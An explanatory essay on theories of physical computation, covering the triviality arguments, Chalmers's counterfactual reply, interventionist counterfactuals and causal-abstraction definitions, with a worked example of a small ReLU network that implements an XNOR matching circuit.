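# Causal models and causal abstraction as accounts of when a physical system implements a computation

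## What does it take for a physical system to run a computation?

A theory of implementation explains what must be true of a physical system for it to run a given computation. Philosophers need such a theory because computations, as mathematicians define them, are abstract. An algorithm for sorting a list has no weight or location, unlike the laptop that runs it, and a physicist could describe everything that happens inside the laptop without mentioning lists. Implementation is the relation that holds between the laptop and the algorithm when the laptop runs that algorithm rather than another one or none.

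People can easily tell a calculator from a rock, but it is hard to say why one computes and the other doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* asks this question. A physical system doesn't compute merely because a program can simulate it, since programs can also simulate rivers and planetary systems. The answer matters most for systems that nobody designed to run a particular algorithm. Cognitive scientists propose that the brain computes, and interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained neural networks, propose that a network has learned a particular procedure. If such claims were true of every physical system, establishing one would not be a discovery about the brain or the network.

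One recent answer, which uses tools from the study of causation, is that a machine runs an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the machine. This means that, when both are described as systems of causes and effects, the algorithm is a faithful simplification of the machine. The motivation for such an elaborate account is that a much simpler one fails.

### The simple mapping account

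In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested an account now called the simple mapping account. A computation moves through a series of states according to a rule. On this account, a physical system performs the computation if there is a mapping from its physical states to the computational states such that, whenever the system is in a state that maps to *s*₁ and the rule takes *s*₁ to *s*₂, the system next enters a state that maps to *s*₂. Many physical states can map to the same computational state, as when an engineer counts every voltage above some threshold as a 1.

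This counts far too much as computation, even though it sounds reasonable. The encyclopedia's example is a rock in the morning sun that warms one degree at a time from *T* to *T*+3. Suppose somebody logs each temperature and labels the entries afterwards.

| Logged temperature | Labels for a two-state switch | Labels for a three-state counter |
|---|---|---|
| *T* | 0 | A |
| *T*+1 | 1 | B |
| *T*+2 | 0 | C |
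| *T*+3 | 1 | A |

Under the labels in the middle column, the rock implemented a device that flips between 0 and 1, while under those in the right-hand column it implemented a counter that cycles through A, B and C on the same morning. Both labellings satisfy the account because the person with the log chose the labels after seeing the run and could pick whichever ones produced the required transitions.

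Putnam later turned this trick into a theorem. His book *Representation and Reality* (1988) states that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton" (quoted in Giunti 2017, *What is a physical realization*). A finite automaton is a machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. An open system is one exposed to outside influences. Putnam argued that radiation from natural clocks keeps changing such a system, so its total physical state never repeats.

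Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof using a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between A and B, one state a minute, and so goes through ABABABA. He calls the collection of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute *s*₁, the collection for the second minute *s*₂, and so on up to *s*₇. He then defines physical state *a* as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇", and *b* as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆", so the rock goes through *abababa*. Since no total state repeats, none belongs to both *a* and *b*. The argument does not depend on the system being a rock or on the choice of automaton.

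The philosopher John Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He said that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movements in the wall had the same form as the program. He also said that a big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. As Shagrir points out in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Searle never proved this, though Jack Copeland later supplied a proof under certain assumptions. The idea is older than either argument. In the 1970s, Ian Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water in the sun whose states, suitably grouped, mirror the functional organisation of a human being.

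Philosophers call these triviality arguments, and their consequences extend beyond the philosophy of mind. Shagrir gives the example of placing *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard so that none attacks another. One known algorithm needs exponentially many steps, while others finish in polynomial time, and computer scientists put effort into finding the faster ones. If the triviality arguments are right, a rock is already running all of these algorithms. Putnam himself was arguing against the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. Together with his theorem, that view implies that the rock has a mind, which he took as a reason to give up the view.

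### Chalmers's reply

Both labellings of the warming rock came from a single run. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 paper on objections to machine consciousness, uses multiplication to explain why that is not enough. The fact that a system's states once lined up with 3 × 3 = 9 does not mean that it multiplies. Other inputs would also have to have led to correct products. Chalmers made this counterfactual requirement the core of his account. If the system were in state *a*, however it got there, it would have to go into state *b*. The warming rock fails this requirement because at temperature *T* in the evening it would cool instead of warming. Putnam's rock has a further defect. An automaton may have states that never come up on a given run, and his construction provides no physical states to stand for them.

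Chalmers went on to show that this repair is too weak by itself. His argument uses a system with a clock, which steps reliably through an endless series of different states, and a dial, which stays wherever somebody sets it. With the dial at 1, we label the clock's states to follow one run of the automaton. If that run misses some of the automaton's states, we set the dial to 2 and label a run that starts from one of them, and so on until every state has a label. All the transitions are then lawful, so any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Adding inputs makes this harder, because the system must respond differently to different inputs, but a system with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs still implements every automaton that shares its input-output behaviour. Chalmers's example is a device that always outputs zero. With a dial and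 such a record, it counts as carrying out an exhaustive test for prime numbers that prints zero whether or not the number is prime. He found this result quite counterintuitive.

Chalmers's solution was to require states to have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, each with its own value, and the rule gives each component's next value from the current values of the components and the inputs. To implement one, a physical system needs a separate region for each component, and the regions must interact correctly in every combination of values, including combinations that never arise in practice, which relabelling a log cannot achieve. Chalmers admits that some fake implementations remain possible in principle, in which every part stores the entire previous state of the system, but with three components, such a system would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷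 times its original size after a hundred steps. He wanted to exclude these too, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but left the details open.

Searle had anticipated this kind of reply, and granted that a definition that mentioned causal relations among program states could probably keep walls from counting as running Wordstar. His deeper objection was that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1, so computation exists only relative to someone who interprets the system. People still make this argument. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses a device that is an AND gate under one interpretation and an OR gate under another. One such device is a component whose output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high, which computes AND if high voltage is read as 1 and OR if low voltage is.

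This is true, and Chalmers accepts that an observer may choose among several correct descriptions of one system. But the physics limits the choice. Swapping the labels on any combination of the component's three wires never turns it into a gate that tests whether its inputs are equal. The observer therefore has far less freedom than the claim that a wall runs every program would require.

Other philosophers have restricted the mapping differently, or asked for something besides a mapping:

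- On the mechanistic account, a system computes only if its parts are organised to perform that function, and Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, adds that a theory of implementation should cover timing and breakdowns, which Chalmers's automata leave out.
- On the semantic account, only states that represent something can be computational states; Shagrir thinks that Chalmers largely escapes the triviality arguments, but that rocks and stomachs implement formal structures without computing anything.
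- On the robust mapping account of Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to, and the rock fails because its temperature reveals which of the two 1s it has reached.

### A circuit as a causal model

Chalmers's reply relies heavily on the idea that a system's causal structure mirrors the structure of a computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) keep this idea and aim to define the mirroring exactly. They assume that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, which some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny. Their basic tool is the causal model, which is standard in statistics and computer science.

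A causal model is a pair (**V**, *F*). **V** is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values. *F* contains one function for each variable, called its mechanism, which determines the variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. In the simplest case, no variable depends on itself, even indirectly. We run the model by computing the variables without parents first, then each remaining variable once its parents have values.

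Their running example is a small circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each of them 0 or 1. It uses one kind of gate, XNOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they differ. The mechanisms are:

- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

The circuit solves a simple version of a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. B1 records whether the first pair matches, B2 records whether the second pair matches, and C compares B1 with B2.

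If the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair matches, so B1 is 1. The second pair doesn't match, so B2 is 0. B1 and B2 differ, so C is 0.

Now intervene. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism as it was. Hold B2 at 1, with the same inputs:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
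| B2 held at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C changes from 0 to 1 because it still depends on B2, so the circuit now treats a mismatched pair as a matching one. A3 and A4 keep their values because B2 does not affect them. While the intervention lasts, B2 no longer depends on them, so flipping A4 changes nothing downstream.

Someone could set a row of seven light bulbs by hand to match the top row of the table. The bulbs would record that one run accurately, but switching on the sixth would leave the seventh dark. They have the right values but none of the right mechanisms, and labelling the rock's log had the same problem.

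Interventions can also distinguish algorithms that give the same output for every input. Suppose we rewire the circuit so that one inner gate compares A1 with A3 and the other compares A2 with A4, with C again comparing the two results. Both versions output 1 exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1, so they agree on all sixteen possible inputs. But if we hold the second inner gate fixed, the output depends only on A1 and A2 in the original, where that gate is B2, and only on A1 and A3 in the rewired version. Someone who could intervene inside the device could therefore tell which algorithm it ran, provided they knew which parts to count as the inner variables.

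Other kinds of computation fit the same format. Alan Turing defined computability in terms of a simple tape-reading device, now called a Turing machine. Its variables can be the cells of the tape, and an intervention holds a cell at some symbol and prevents the machine from rewriting it. In Chalmers's automata, the variables are the components.

Geiger and colleagues propose describing both the physical system and the algorithm as causal models. The system's model is low-level, with variables such as voltages or the activations of a network's units, and the algorithm's model is high-level. The system implements the algorithm if the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the low-level one. Roughly, this means that intervening on the system and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then making it on the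 algorithm. The formal definition specifies which translations and corresponding interventions are allowed, and how much it rules out depends on how permissive it is. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any translation is allowed then, under mild conditions, a neural network that solves a task implements every algorithm for solving it.

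## What do claims about what a machine would have done mean?

The claim that a circuit implements an algorithm includes many claims about runs that never take place. Some are about other inputs. The matching circuit output 0 for the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, but it would have output 1 if the last input had been 1. Others are about changes inside the circuit. With the original inputs, C would have been 1 if B2 had been 1. Implementation needs both kinds of claim. Changing the inputs alone can't distinguish the circuit's two wirings, which give the same output for all sixteen combinations, and making internal changes on only one combination wouldn't show how the circuit behaves on the other fifteen.

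Philosophers call such statements counterfactuals, and they disagree about what makes one true. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) sets out the difficulty. In a deterministic system, the starting conditions and the laws fix everything that happens. So if B2 had been 1, either the starting conditions would have differed or something would have broken the laws. The answer to a counterfactual question often depends on which of these we imagine.

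### Closest worlds and surgery

The best-known account comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis (*Counterfactuals*, 1973). On this account, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in all the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on how closeness is measured. Lewis kept the background conditions as they were and allowed a "small miracle", a local violation of law that brings A about. But Halpern and Pass (2025) point out in *Causality Without Causal Models* that the definition also works with other measures of closeness. On some of these, the closest world obeys every law and has a different past, which philosophers call a backtracking reading.

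The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced Lewis's miracle with the intervention, which changes a variable without changing its causes. The philosopher James Woodward built a theory of causal explanation on the same idea, and people who read counterfactuals this way call themselves interventionists.

A circuit with two gates shows how the surgical and backtracking readings come apart. Its inputs are A1 and A2, and its mechanisms are:

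- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- C = XNOR(B1, A2)

With both inputs at 1, B1 and C are also 1. What would C have been if B1 had been 0?

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Surgery: set B1 to 0, leave the inputs alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backtracking: A1 would have differed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Backtracking: A2 would have differed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Surgery gives one answer. Backtracking gives two candidates that disagree about C, and neither is obviously closer to the actual run.

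Beyond the ambiguity, the main reason implementation needs surgery is that backtracking counterfactuals can't always distinguish a device that implements an algorithm from one that doesn't. In this circuit, C equals A1 on all four possible inputs. Somebody could therefore build a second device with the same B1 gate but a plain wire from A1 to C, so that B1 affects nothing else. The two devices go through exactly the same states on every input. A backtracking reading only picks among those states, so it gives the same answers for both. But if we set B1 to 0 with both inputs at 1, C changes in the first device and stays at 1 in the second. If the algorithm computes C from B1, then, taking the variables at face value, only the first device implements it.

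Interpretability researchers run into components like B1 in the second device, which carries information about whether the inputs match even though nothing downstream depends on it. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) discusses language models that refuse some requests. If a researcher can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the activations correlate with refusal, but the model doesn't necessarily use them to decide.

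Backtracking is useful when, for example, an engineer finds a wrong voltage and asks what must have happened upstream. Psychologists have found that people switch between the two readings depending on context. Von Kügelgen and colleagues defend both readings and give a numerical example in which backtracking allows many answers. X is 1, Y is X plus a background term of 1, and Z is X + Y − 1, so Y and Z are both 2. If surgery sets Y to 3, Z becomes 3. If we backtrack from Y being 3, Z is 3 when the background term accounts for the change in Y, 4 when X does, and 3.5 when they share it equally. The change can be divided between them in infinitely many other ways.

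Lewis's and Pearl's accounts are logically closer than this contrast suggests. In *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, Halpern (2011) proved that causal models without feedback obey the same logical laws as a subclass of Lewis's structures, provided that the "if" part assigns definite values to variables. The result doesn't cover "If B1 or B2 had been 0", which doesn't specify which mechanism to replace. The match also fails for some models with feedback. An interventionist can therefore still talk about possible worlds when describing an acyclic circuit, once they have settled which worlds count as closest.

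### Changing one part and leaving the rest alone

Surgery makes sense only if each mechanism can be replaced without disturbing the others, a condition interventionists call modularity. Geiger and colleagues build this condition into their account by requiring the permitted operations to form an "intervention algebra", which means that they obey the same algebraic laws as ordinary interventions. For example, two operations on different variables must give the same result in either order.

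Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an intervention need only be possible in principle, so nobody has to be able to carry it out. We can say that the moon causes the tides, although no one can move the moon, because we know well enough what moving it would do. The imagined change must affect the outcome only through the variable in question. A theory of implementation has to allow such interventions, because no one can carry out most of the ones that would settle what a brain computes.

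An intervention that is possible "in principle" may not be possible on a physical machine. Suppose two gates share a power supply, and somebody forces one gate's output low by shorting it to ground. The extra current may lower the supply voltage and change what the other gate does. A better technique would avoid this side effect. But if a single component performs part of the function of both gates, there may be no physical change that sets B1 and leaves B2's mechanism alone. We could say how a machine with separate components would behave, but that is a claim about a different machine, and the causal model of the original probably has the wrong variables.

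A researcher can overwrite any activation in a trained neural network, which makes these networks look much easier. But the researcher does this in software, by running a slightly different program, so the chip executes instructions it would not otherwise have executed. We therefore also need to know what it means to intervene on a running program.

### Programs as causal models

To explain what a Turing machine would have done if certain tape cells had been held fixed, Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* defines an operation that turns one program into another. The new program sets those cells first and then runs the old program, ignoring any instruction to overwrite them.

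This sounds like surgery on a circuit, but it can behave differently. Icard's example concerns Alf and two neighbours, Bea and Cam. If Alf is in trouble, each neighbour looks to see whether the other is already helping, and if not, prepares to go and doesn't look again. A is 1 if Alf is in trouble, B and C are 1 if Bea and Cam go to help, and D and E are 1 if Bea and Cam intend to. Every variable starts at 0, and the program has four lines:

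1. If A = 1 and C = 0, set D to 1.
2. If A = 1 and B = 0, set E to 1.
3. Set B to D.
4. Set C to E.

If we hold A at 1, the program ends with B and C both at 1, so if Alf were in trouble, both neighbours would go. If we hold both A and B at 1, the condition in line 2 fails, and E and C stay at 0. So if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going to help, Cam would not go.

No acyclic causal model can deliver this pair of answers. There, if setting A to 1 would make B and C both 1, then setting A and B to 1 must also make C 1, since B only keeps the value it would have had anyway. Pearl calls this law composition. Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, worked out which laws survive when arbitrary programs serve as the models:

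| Law | Which programs obey it |
|---|---|
| If X were set to 1, X would be 1 | All |
| If setting X would make Y true, and would make "if Y then Z" true, it would make Z true | All |
| If X were set to 1, either Y would be 1 or Y would be 0 | Deterministic ones |
| Setting X would never make Y both 1 and 0 | Those that always halt |
| Composition | Not all, even among deterministic programs that always halt |

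The fourth law requires programs to halt because "Y would be 1" counts as true if Y is 1 at the end of every run that ends. If a program runs forever, the claim is trivially true.

Their proof bears directly on modularity because it uses programs that can detect interventions on their own variables. Such a program tries to flip a variable and checks whether the value changed. If it didn't, an intervention must be holding the variable in place, and the program can branch to code that runs only in that case. Holding a variable at the value it would end up with anyway can therefore change everything else.

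Both oddities arise because one name covers a variable at several moments. B was 0 when Cam looked and 1 at the end, so holding it at 1 throughout differs from leaving it alone. The puzzle disappears if B-at-the-start and B-at-the-end are separate variables. Ibeling and Icard think it excessive to require time labels in every case, and they may be right about everyday conditionals. There is more reason to require them in a theory of implementation, which has to specify exactly which state of the machine it refers to.

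A year later, in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, Ibeling and Icard (2019) found conditions under which the two approaches, running a program and solving equations, agree. They consider programs that write each variable at most once and produce a full set of values under any computable intervention. They also require that influence run forward in a fixed order, and that holding a variable at the value it would have taken change nothing, which restores composition. Every such program is equivalent to a computable acyclic causal model, and every such model to a program, meaning they give the same results under every computable intervention. Feedforward neural networks belong to this class, so it makes no difference which approach we use for them.

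For programs that make random choices, we also have to hold the outcomes of those choices fixed. *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling 2018) extended the logic to such programs. In an example from Icard, a hare chases a tortoise in random jumps. In one run, the hare jumps one place, rests, then jumps three and catches up at place 4. Icard keeps the later random draws the same, so without the first jump the hare would have reached only place 3 by then and would not have caught up.

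### Olympia

On the interventionist reading, whether a machine implements a program can depend on parts that do nothing during the actual run. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) used this to argue against the view that being conscious is a matter of running the right program. His example was Olympia, an imaginary machine that works with water.

To build Olympia, we record every step that an ordinary machine takes on one particular input. Then we lay out a row of troughs, one for each step, with a full trough standing for 1 and an empty one for 0. An arm travels along the row once and fills or empties troughs in the recorded order. A mailing-list post titled *Re: Implementation* gives a small example. The program stores L0 NAND L1 in L0 and clears L1, where NAND gives 0 only if both bits are 1. On the input 0, 1 the record has five steps. The first, fourth and fifth troughs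 stand for L0, are joined by pipes and start empty. The second and third stand for L1, are joined by another pipe and start full. The arm empties the second trough and fills the fourth, which leaves L0 at 1, the correct answer. On the input 1, 1 the answer should be 0, but the arm would still fill the fourth trough.

So far Olympia is a recording, and it fails for the same reason as the warming rock. Maudlin then puts a complete copy of the original machine beside each trough, ready to take over if the water is not at the recorded level. The assembly now gives the right answer for every input, even if somebody tips water into a trough before the arm arrives. On the recorded input, no copy ever moves. The last step is to jam all the copies. The assembly can then no longer handle other inputs, but everything that happens on the recorded input stays the same.

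Maudlin holds that adding an object with no physical effect on a system can't change what the system experiences. The jammed and unjammed assemblies must then be equally conscious on the recorded input, although only one of them is running the program. If so, consciousness can't consist in running a program.

This is a weak objection to the interventionist account of implementation taken by itself, because the two assemblies have different causal models even though they share one run. Similarly, a working smoke alarm and one with a cut wire are both silent on a night without a fire, but only the working one would sound if there were a fire. Like Chalmers, Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, make implementation depend on more than the actual run, and they include perturbations as well as other inputs. Maudlin's conflict needs the further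 premise that consciousness depends only on what a system is actually doing. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computation, and that a computational theory of consciousness remains possible once we separate them.

*Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (Klein 2008) changes the theory of implementation instead. It proposes that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing, so the idle structure isn't needed. The model is a disposition such as fragility. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if dropped, because fragility belongs to the glass. Similarly, a jam elsewhere in the assembly can't take away a disposition of the moving parts.

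This makes the jammed and unjammed assemblies alike, as Maudlin's principle requires, but it is less clear that either then computes anything. The arm fills the fourth trough whatever the input, so it has no disposition to compute NAND. The copies have that disposition but stay still. Klein's reply seems to work better for an ordinary machine whose only jammed parts are those needed for other inputs, because the parts that move still respond to one another as the program requires.

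An interventionist can also treat the two assemblies alike by holding the copies still. Halpern and Pass discuss an example of Lewis's with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. To count her throw as the cause, Halpern and Pearl's definition holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. With that fixed, the bottle wouldn't have broken without Suzy's throw. Maudlin's copies correspond to Billy's rock. If we hold them still, the arm caused the output in both assemblies, and neither implements the program.

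That is a sensible way to ask what caused one output. But a claim of implementation covers every input, so the copies must be free to respond if they count as part of the system. An interventionist must first decide what belongs to the system, then vary the inputs and internal states while leaving any jams in place, because a machine with the jams removed would be a repaired machine.

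## When is one causal model an abstraction of another?

We can learn how a machine behaves by varying its inputs and internal states, but this doesn't show whether an algorithm summarises that behaviour correctly. Total cholesterol is an example from medicine of a summary that failed. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, and put patients on diets that raised or lowered it. Some of these experiments suggested that higher cholesterol raised the risk of heart disease, and others that it lowered the risk.

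In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) attribute the conflict to a bad simplification. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is bad for the heart, and HDL, which is good for it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart, because one raises LDL and the other raises HDL. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect, and any causal model that assigns it one misdescribes the body.

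### Exact transformation

Rubenstein and colleagues wanted a general test for whether two causal models agree about the effects of interventions. Their test compares a low-level model *L* with a high-level model *H*, using two maps. The map τ (tau) translates states, so it takes values for *L*'s variables and returns values for *H*'s. The map ω (omega) translates interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard, *H* is an exact transformation of *L* if, for every low-level intervention *i* that ω translates:

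**τ(Run(*L* under *i*)) = Run(*H* under ω(*i*))**

"Run" stands for the values of all the variables when we run the model. On the left, we intervene and then translate, and on the right, we translate and then intervene. Both must give the same high-level state. Rubenstein and colleagues allowed for random background conditions, so their original version compares probability distributions over states.

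The cholesterol model fails if we translate interventions on LDL and HDL into interventions on their total. Setting LDL to 110 and HDL to 50 gives a total of 160, and so does setting them to 100 and 60. Both interventions would then translate as "set the total to 160", so the high-level model would predict the same risk for both, while the low-level model predicts different risks.

The definition also places two conditions on ω. Every permitted high-level intervention must be the translation of at least one low-level intervention, so that there is some way to carry it out. And ω must preserve order: if one intervention does everything another does and more, its translation must include everything in the other's translation. Rubenstein and colleagues illustrate this ordering with a room that has two light bulbs. Somebody can remove one bulb and later remove the other without undoing the first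 step, and a faithful high-level model must be able to represent the second step without undoing the first.

### Closing the loopholes

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) showed that exact transformation is too easy to achieve. It can hold between any two causal models, such as one of a thermostat and one of a chess program, if we fix the background conditions of each and permit only the empty intervention, which changes nothing. We can then let τ map every state of the thermostat to the one state that the chess program reaches, and the equation holds because there is only one run to check. We can map the chess program to the thermostat in the same way. The warming rock satisfied the simple mapping account for much the same reason.

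Their first repair, uniform transformation, requires that for every probability distribution over the low-level background conditions, some distribution over the high-level ones makes the equation hold. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) still use this version in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. They derive a high-level model from the structure of a low-level one, without starting from a candidate algorithm, and prove that the result is a uniform transformation.

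But Beckers and Halpern found that a contrived choice of ω can still make models with different causal structures count as transformations of each other. Suppose two devices each have two binary variables, X1 and X2. In one device, a wire makes X2 copy X1. In the other, X1 and X2 are unconnected and have separate outside sources. Suppose also that the only allowed interventions are setting X1 in the wired device and setting both variables to the same value in the unwired one. If ω translates "set X1 to 0" as "set X1 and X2 to 0", and likewise for 1, the resulting states always match. Each device then counts as a uniform transformation of the other, even though X2 matches X1 in the unwired device only because ω's translation sets both.

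Another loophole is to add a switch to the high-level model that corresponds to nothing at the low level. The two models behave identically when the switch is on, but the high-level model can do anything when it is off. If τ always gives the switch the value "on", the equation never covers the case where it is off.

Beckers and Halpern's notion of τ-abstraction closes both loopholes. It requires τ to reach every high-level state, which excludes the extra switch. It also derives ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose it. A low-level intervention translates as a given high-level one only if τ translates the low-level states compatible with the first into exactly the high-level states compatible with the second. In the wire example, τ leaves every state unchanged, so "set X1 to 0" can only translate as itself.

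Under this rule, many low-level interventions have no translation. Beckers and Halpern describe 99 voters in three groups of 33, and a high-level model that records only each group's total. Setting all 33 votes in a group fixes its total. Making one voter vote yes rules out a total of zero but doesn't fix the total, so no high-level intervention corresponds to it.

A modeller could still leave awkward interventions off the permitted list. Strong τ-abstraction prevents this by requiring every high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart, and the equation to hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation. Some sensible models fail this test. Suppose the low-level variables are the pixels of a 100-by-100 black-and-white image, and the high-level variables count the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. The two halves share a quarter of the image, so the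 counts can't differ by more than 2,500. Because a modeller can't always set one count and leave the other completely free, the counts are a τ-abstraction of the pixels but not a strong one.

The narrowest definition in the series is constructive abstraction. We sort the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and may put any leftover variables in an extra group that we ignore. The value of each high-level variable must depend only on its own group. Beckers and Halpern expected this version to come up most often in practice. They also conjectured that strong abstractions are always constructive, given a few minor technical conditions that they did not specify. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong abstractions that are not constructive, so those conditions would have to exclude them for the conjecture to hold.

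Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, kept the separate groups but relaxed other requirements to suit the theory to neural networks. They left out probability, since the networks they study are deterministic, and treated inputs as variables that a researcher can set. Ordinary interventions replace a mechanism with a constant, but they also allowed what they call interventionals, which can modify the mechanism instead.

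One of their examples is an operation that takes whatever number a variable's mechanism would have produced and sets its tens digit to 7, keeping the other digits. An ordinary intervention can't do this because it fixes the whole number. Yet operations that set single digits form an intervention algebra, as ordinary interventions do, so we can treat each digit as a separate variable. Besides the rule about order, this requires that if we set the same digit twice, only the later setting counts. An operation that flips a bit breaks that requirement, because flipping twice restores the original value. We need this extra freedom for neural networks because they often spread one concept over many units that also carry other concepts, and then we find separate groups only after we redescribe the units in new variables.

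### A network that implements the matching circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example small enough to check by hand. It is a neural network with thirteen variables, and the matching circuit, with its XNOR gates B1, B2 and C, is a constructive abstraction of it. The network has four inputs (X1 to X4), two hidden layers of four units each (H1 to H4 and G1 to G4) and an output Y. Its mechanisms use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers alone:

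- H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) and H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4) and H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)
- G1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4) and G2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
- G3 = ReLU(H1 + H2) and G4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)
- Y = ReLU(G1 + G2 − 0.99 × G3 − 0.99 × G4)

When the network runs normally, at most one of H1 and H2 is above zero, so their sum is the distance between X1 and X2. Call this distance *a*, and call the distance between X3 and X4 *b*. Then G1 + G2 is |*a* − *b*| and G3 + G4 is *a* + *b*, which gives:

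Y = ReLU(|*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*))

The units correspond to the circuit's variables as follows.

| Circuit variable | Network units | How to read its value |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | X1, X2, X3, X4 respectively | The same number |
| B1 | H1 and H2 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | H3 and H4 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | Y | 1 if Y is 0, and 0 if Y is positive |
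| None | G1, G2, G3, G4 | No reading |

With inputs 1, 0, 0, 0, the first pair differs and the second matches, so *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Y is then 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which we read as C = 0. With inputs 1, 0, 1, 0, both pairs differ, so *a* and *b* are both 1. ReLU turns 0 − 1.98 into 0, which we read as C = 1. The circuit gives the same outputs in both cases.

The weights of −0.99 must be negative and slightly less than 1 in magnitude. With +0.99, the second run would give 1.98, which we would read as C = 0, and we would get C = 1 only when both pairs matched. With −1, Y would be 0 on every input, because |*a* − *b*| is never larger than *a* + *b*.

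We also have to intervene on the hidden units. With inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, holding B2 at 1 changed the circuit's output from 0 to 1. To make the same change in the network, we hold H3 and H4 both at 0. This lowers *b* from 1 to 0, so Y falls from 0.01 to 0, which we again read as C = 1. Two interventions on the network translate as "set B1 to 0", one holding H1 at 1 and H2 at 0, and the other holding H1 at 0 and H2 at 1. Both change *a* to 1, so they have the same effect on Y.

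The first hidden layer affects Y only through its two sums, *a* and *b*, so we don't have to try every intervention separately. If the inputs are 0 or 1 and we set hidden units only to pairs of values that such inputs produce, there are four cases to check.

| *a* | *b* | B1 | B2 | Y | C as read from Y | XNOR(B1, B2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
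| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns agree in every row, whether *a* and *b* came from the inputs or from somebody overwriting the hidden units. B1 and B2 also depend on the inputs in the right way, since H1 equals H2 exactly when X1 equals X2, and likewise for the second pair. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a larger network of the same kind that compares shapes instead of bits. They checked the equation for it with code, since there are 531,441 ways to choose an input and then set both middle variables to values from other inputs.

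They also proved that grouping variables can always be broken into three steps. In the example, we first drop G1 to G4 and connect the first hidden layer directly to the output. We then merge H1 and H2 into one variable whose values are pairs of numbers, and do the same with H3 and H4. Finally, we merge values, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become B1 = 0. The mistake in the cholesterol model was in the last step. Treating LDL and HDL as one variable whose values are pairs would have been harmless, but adding them together merged pairs that have different effects on the heart.

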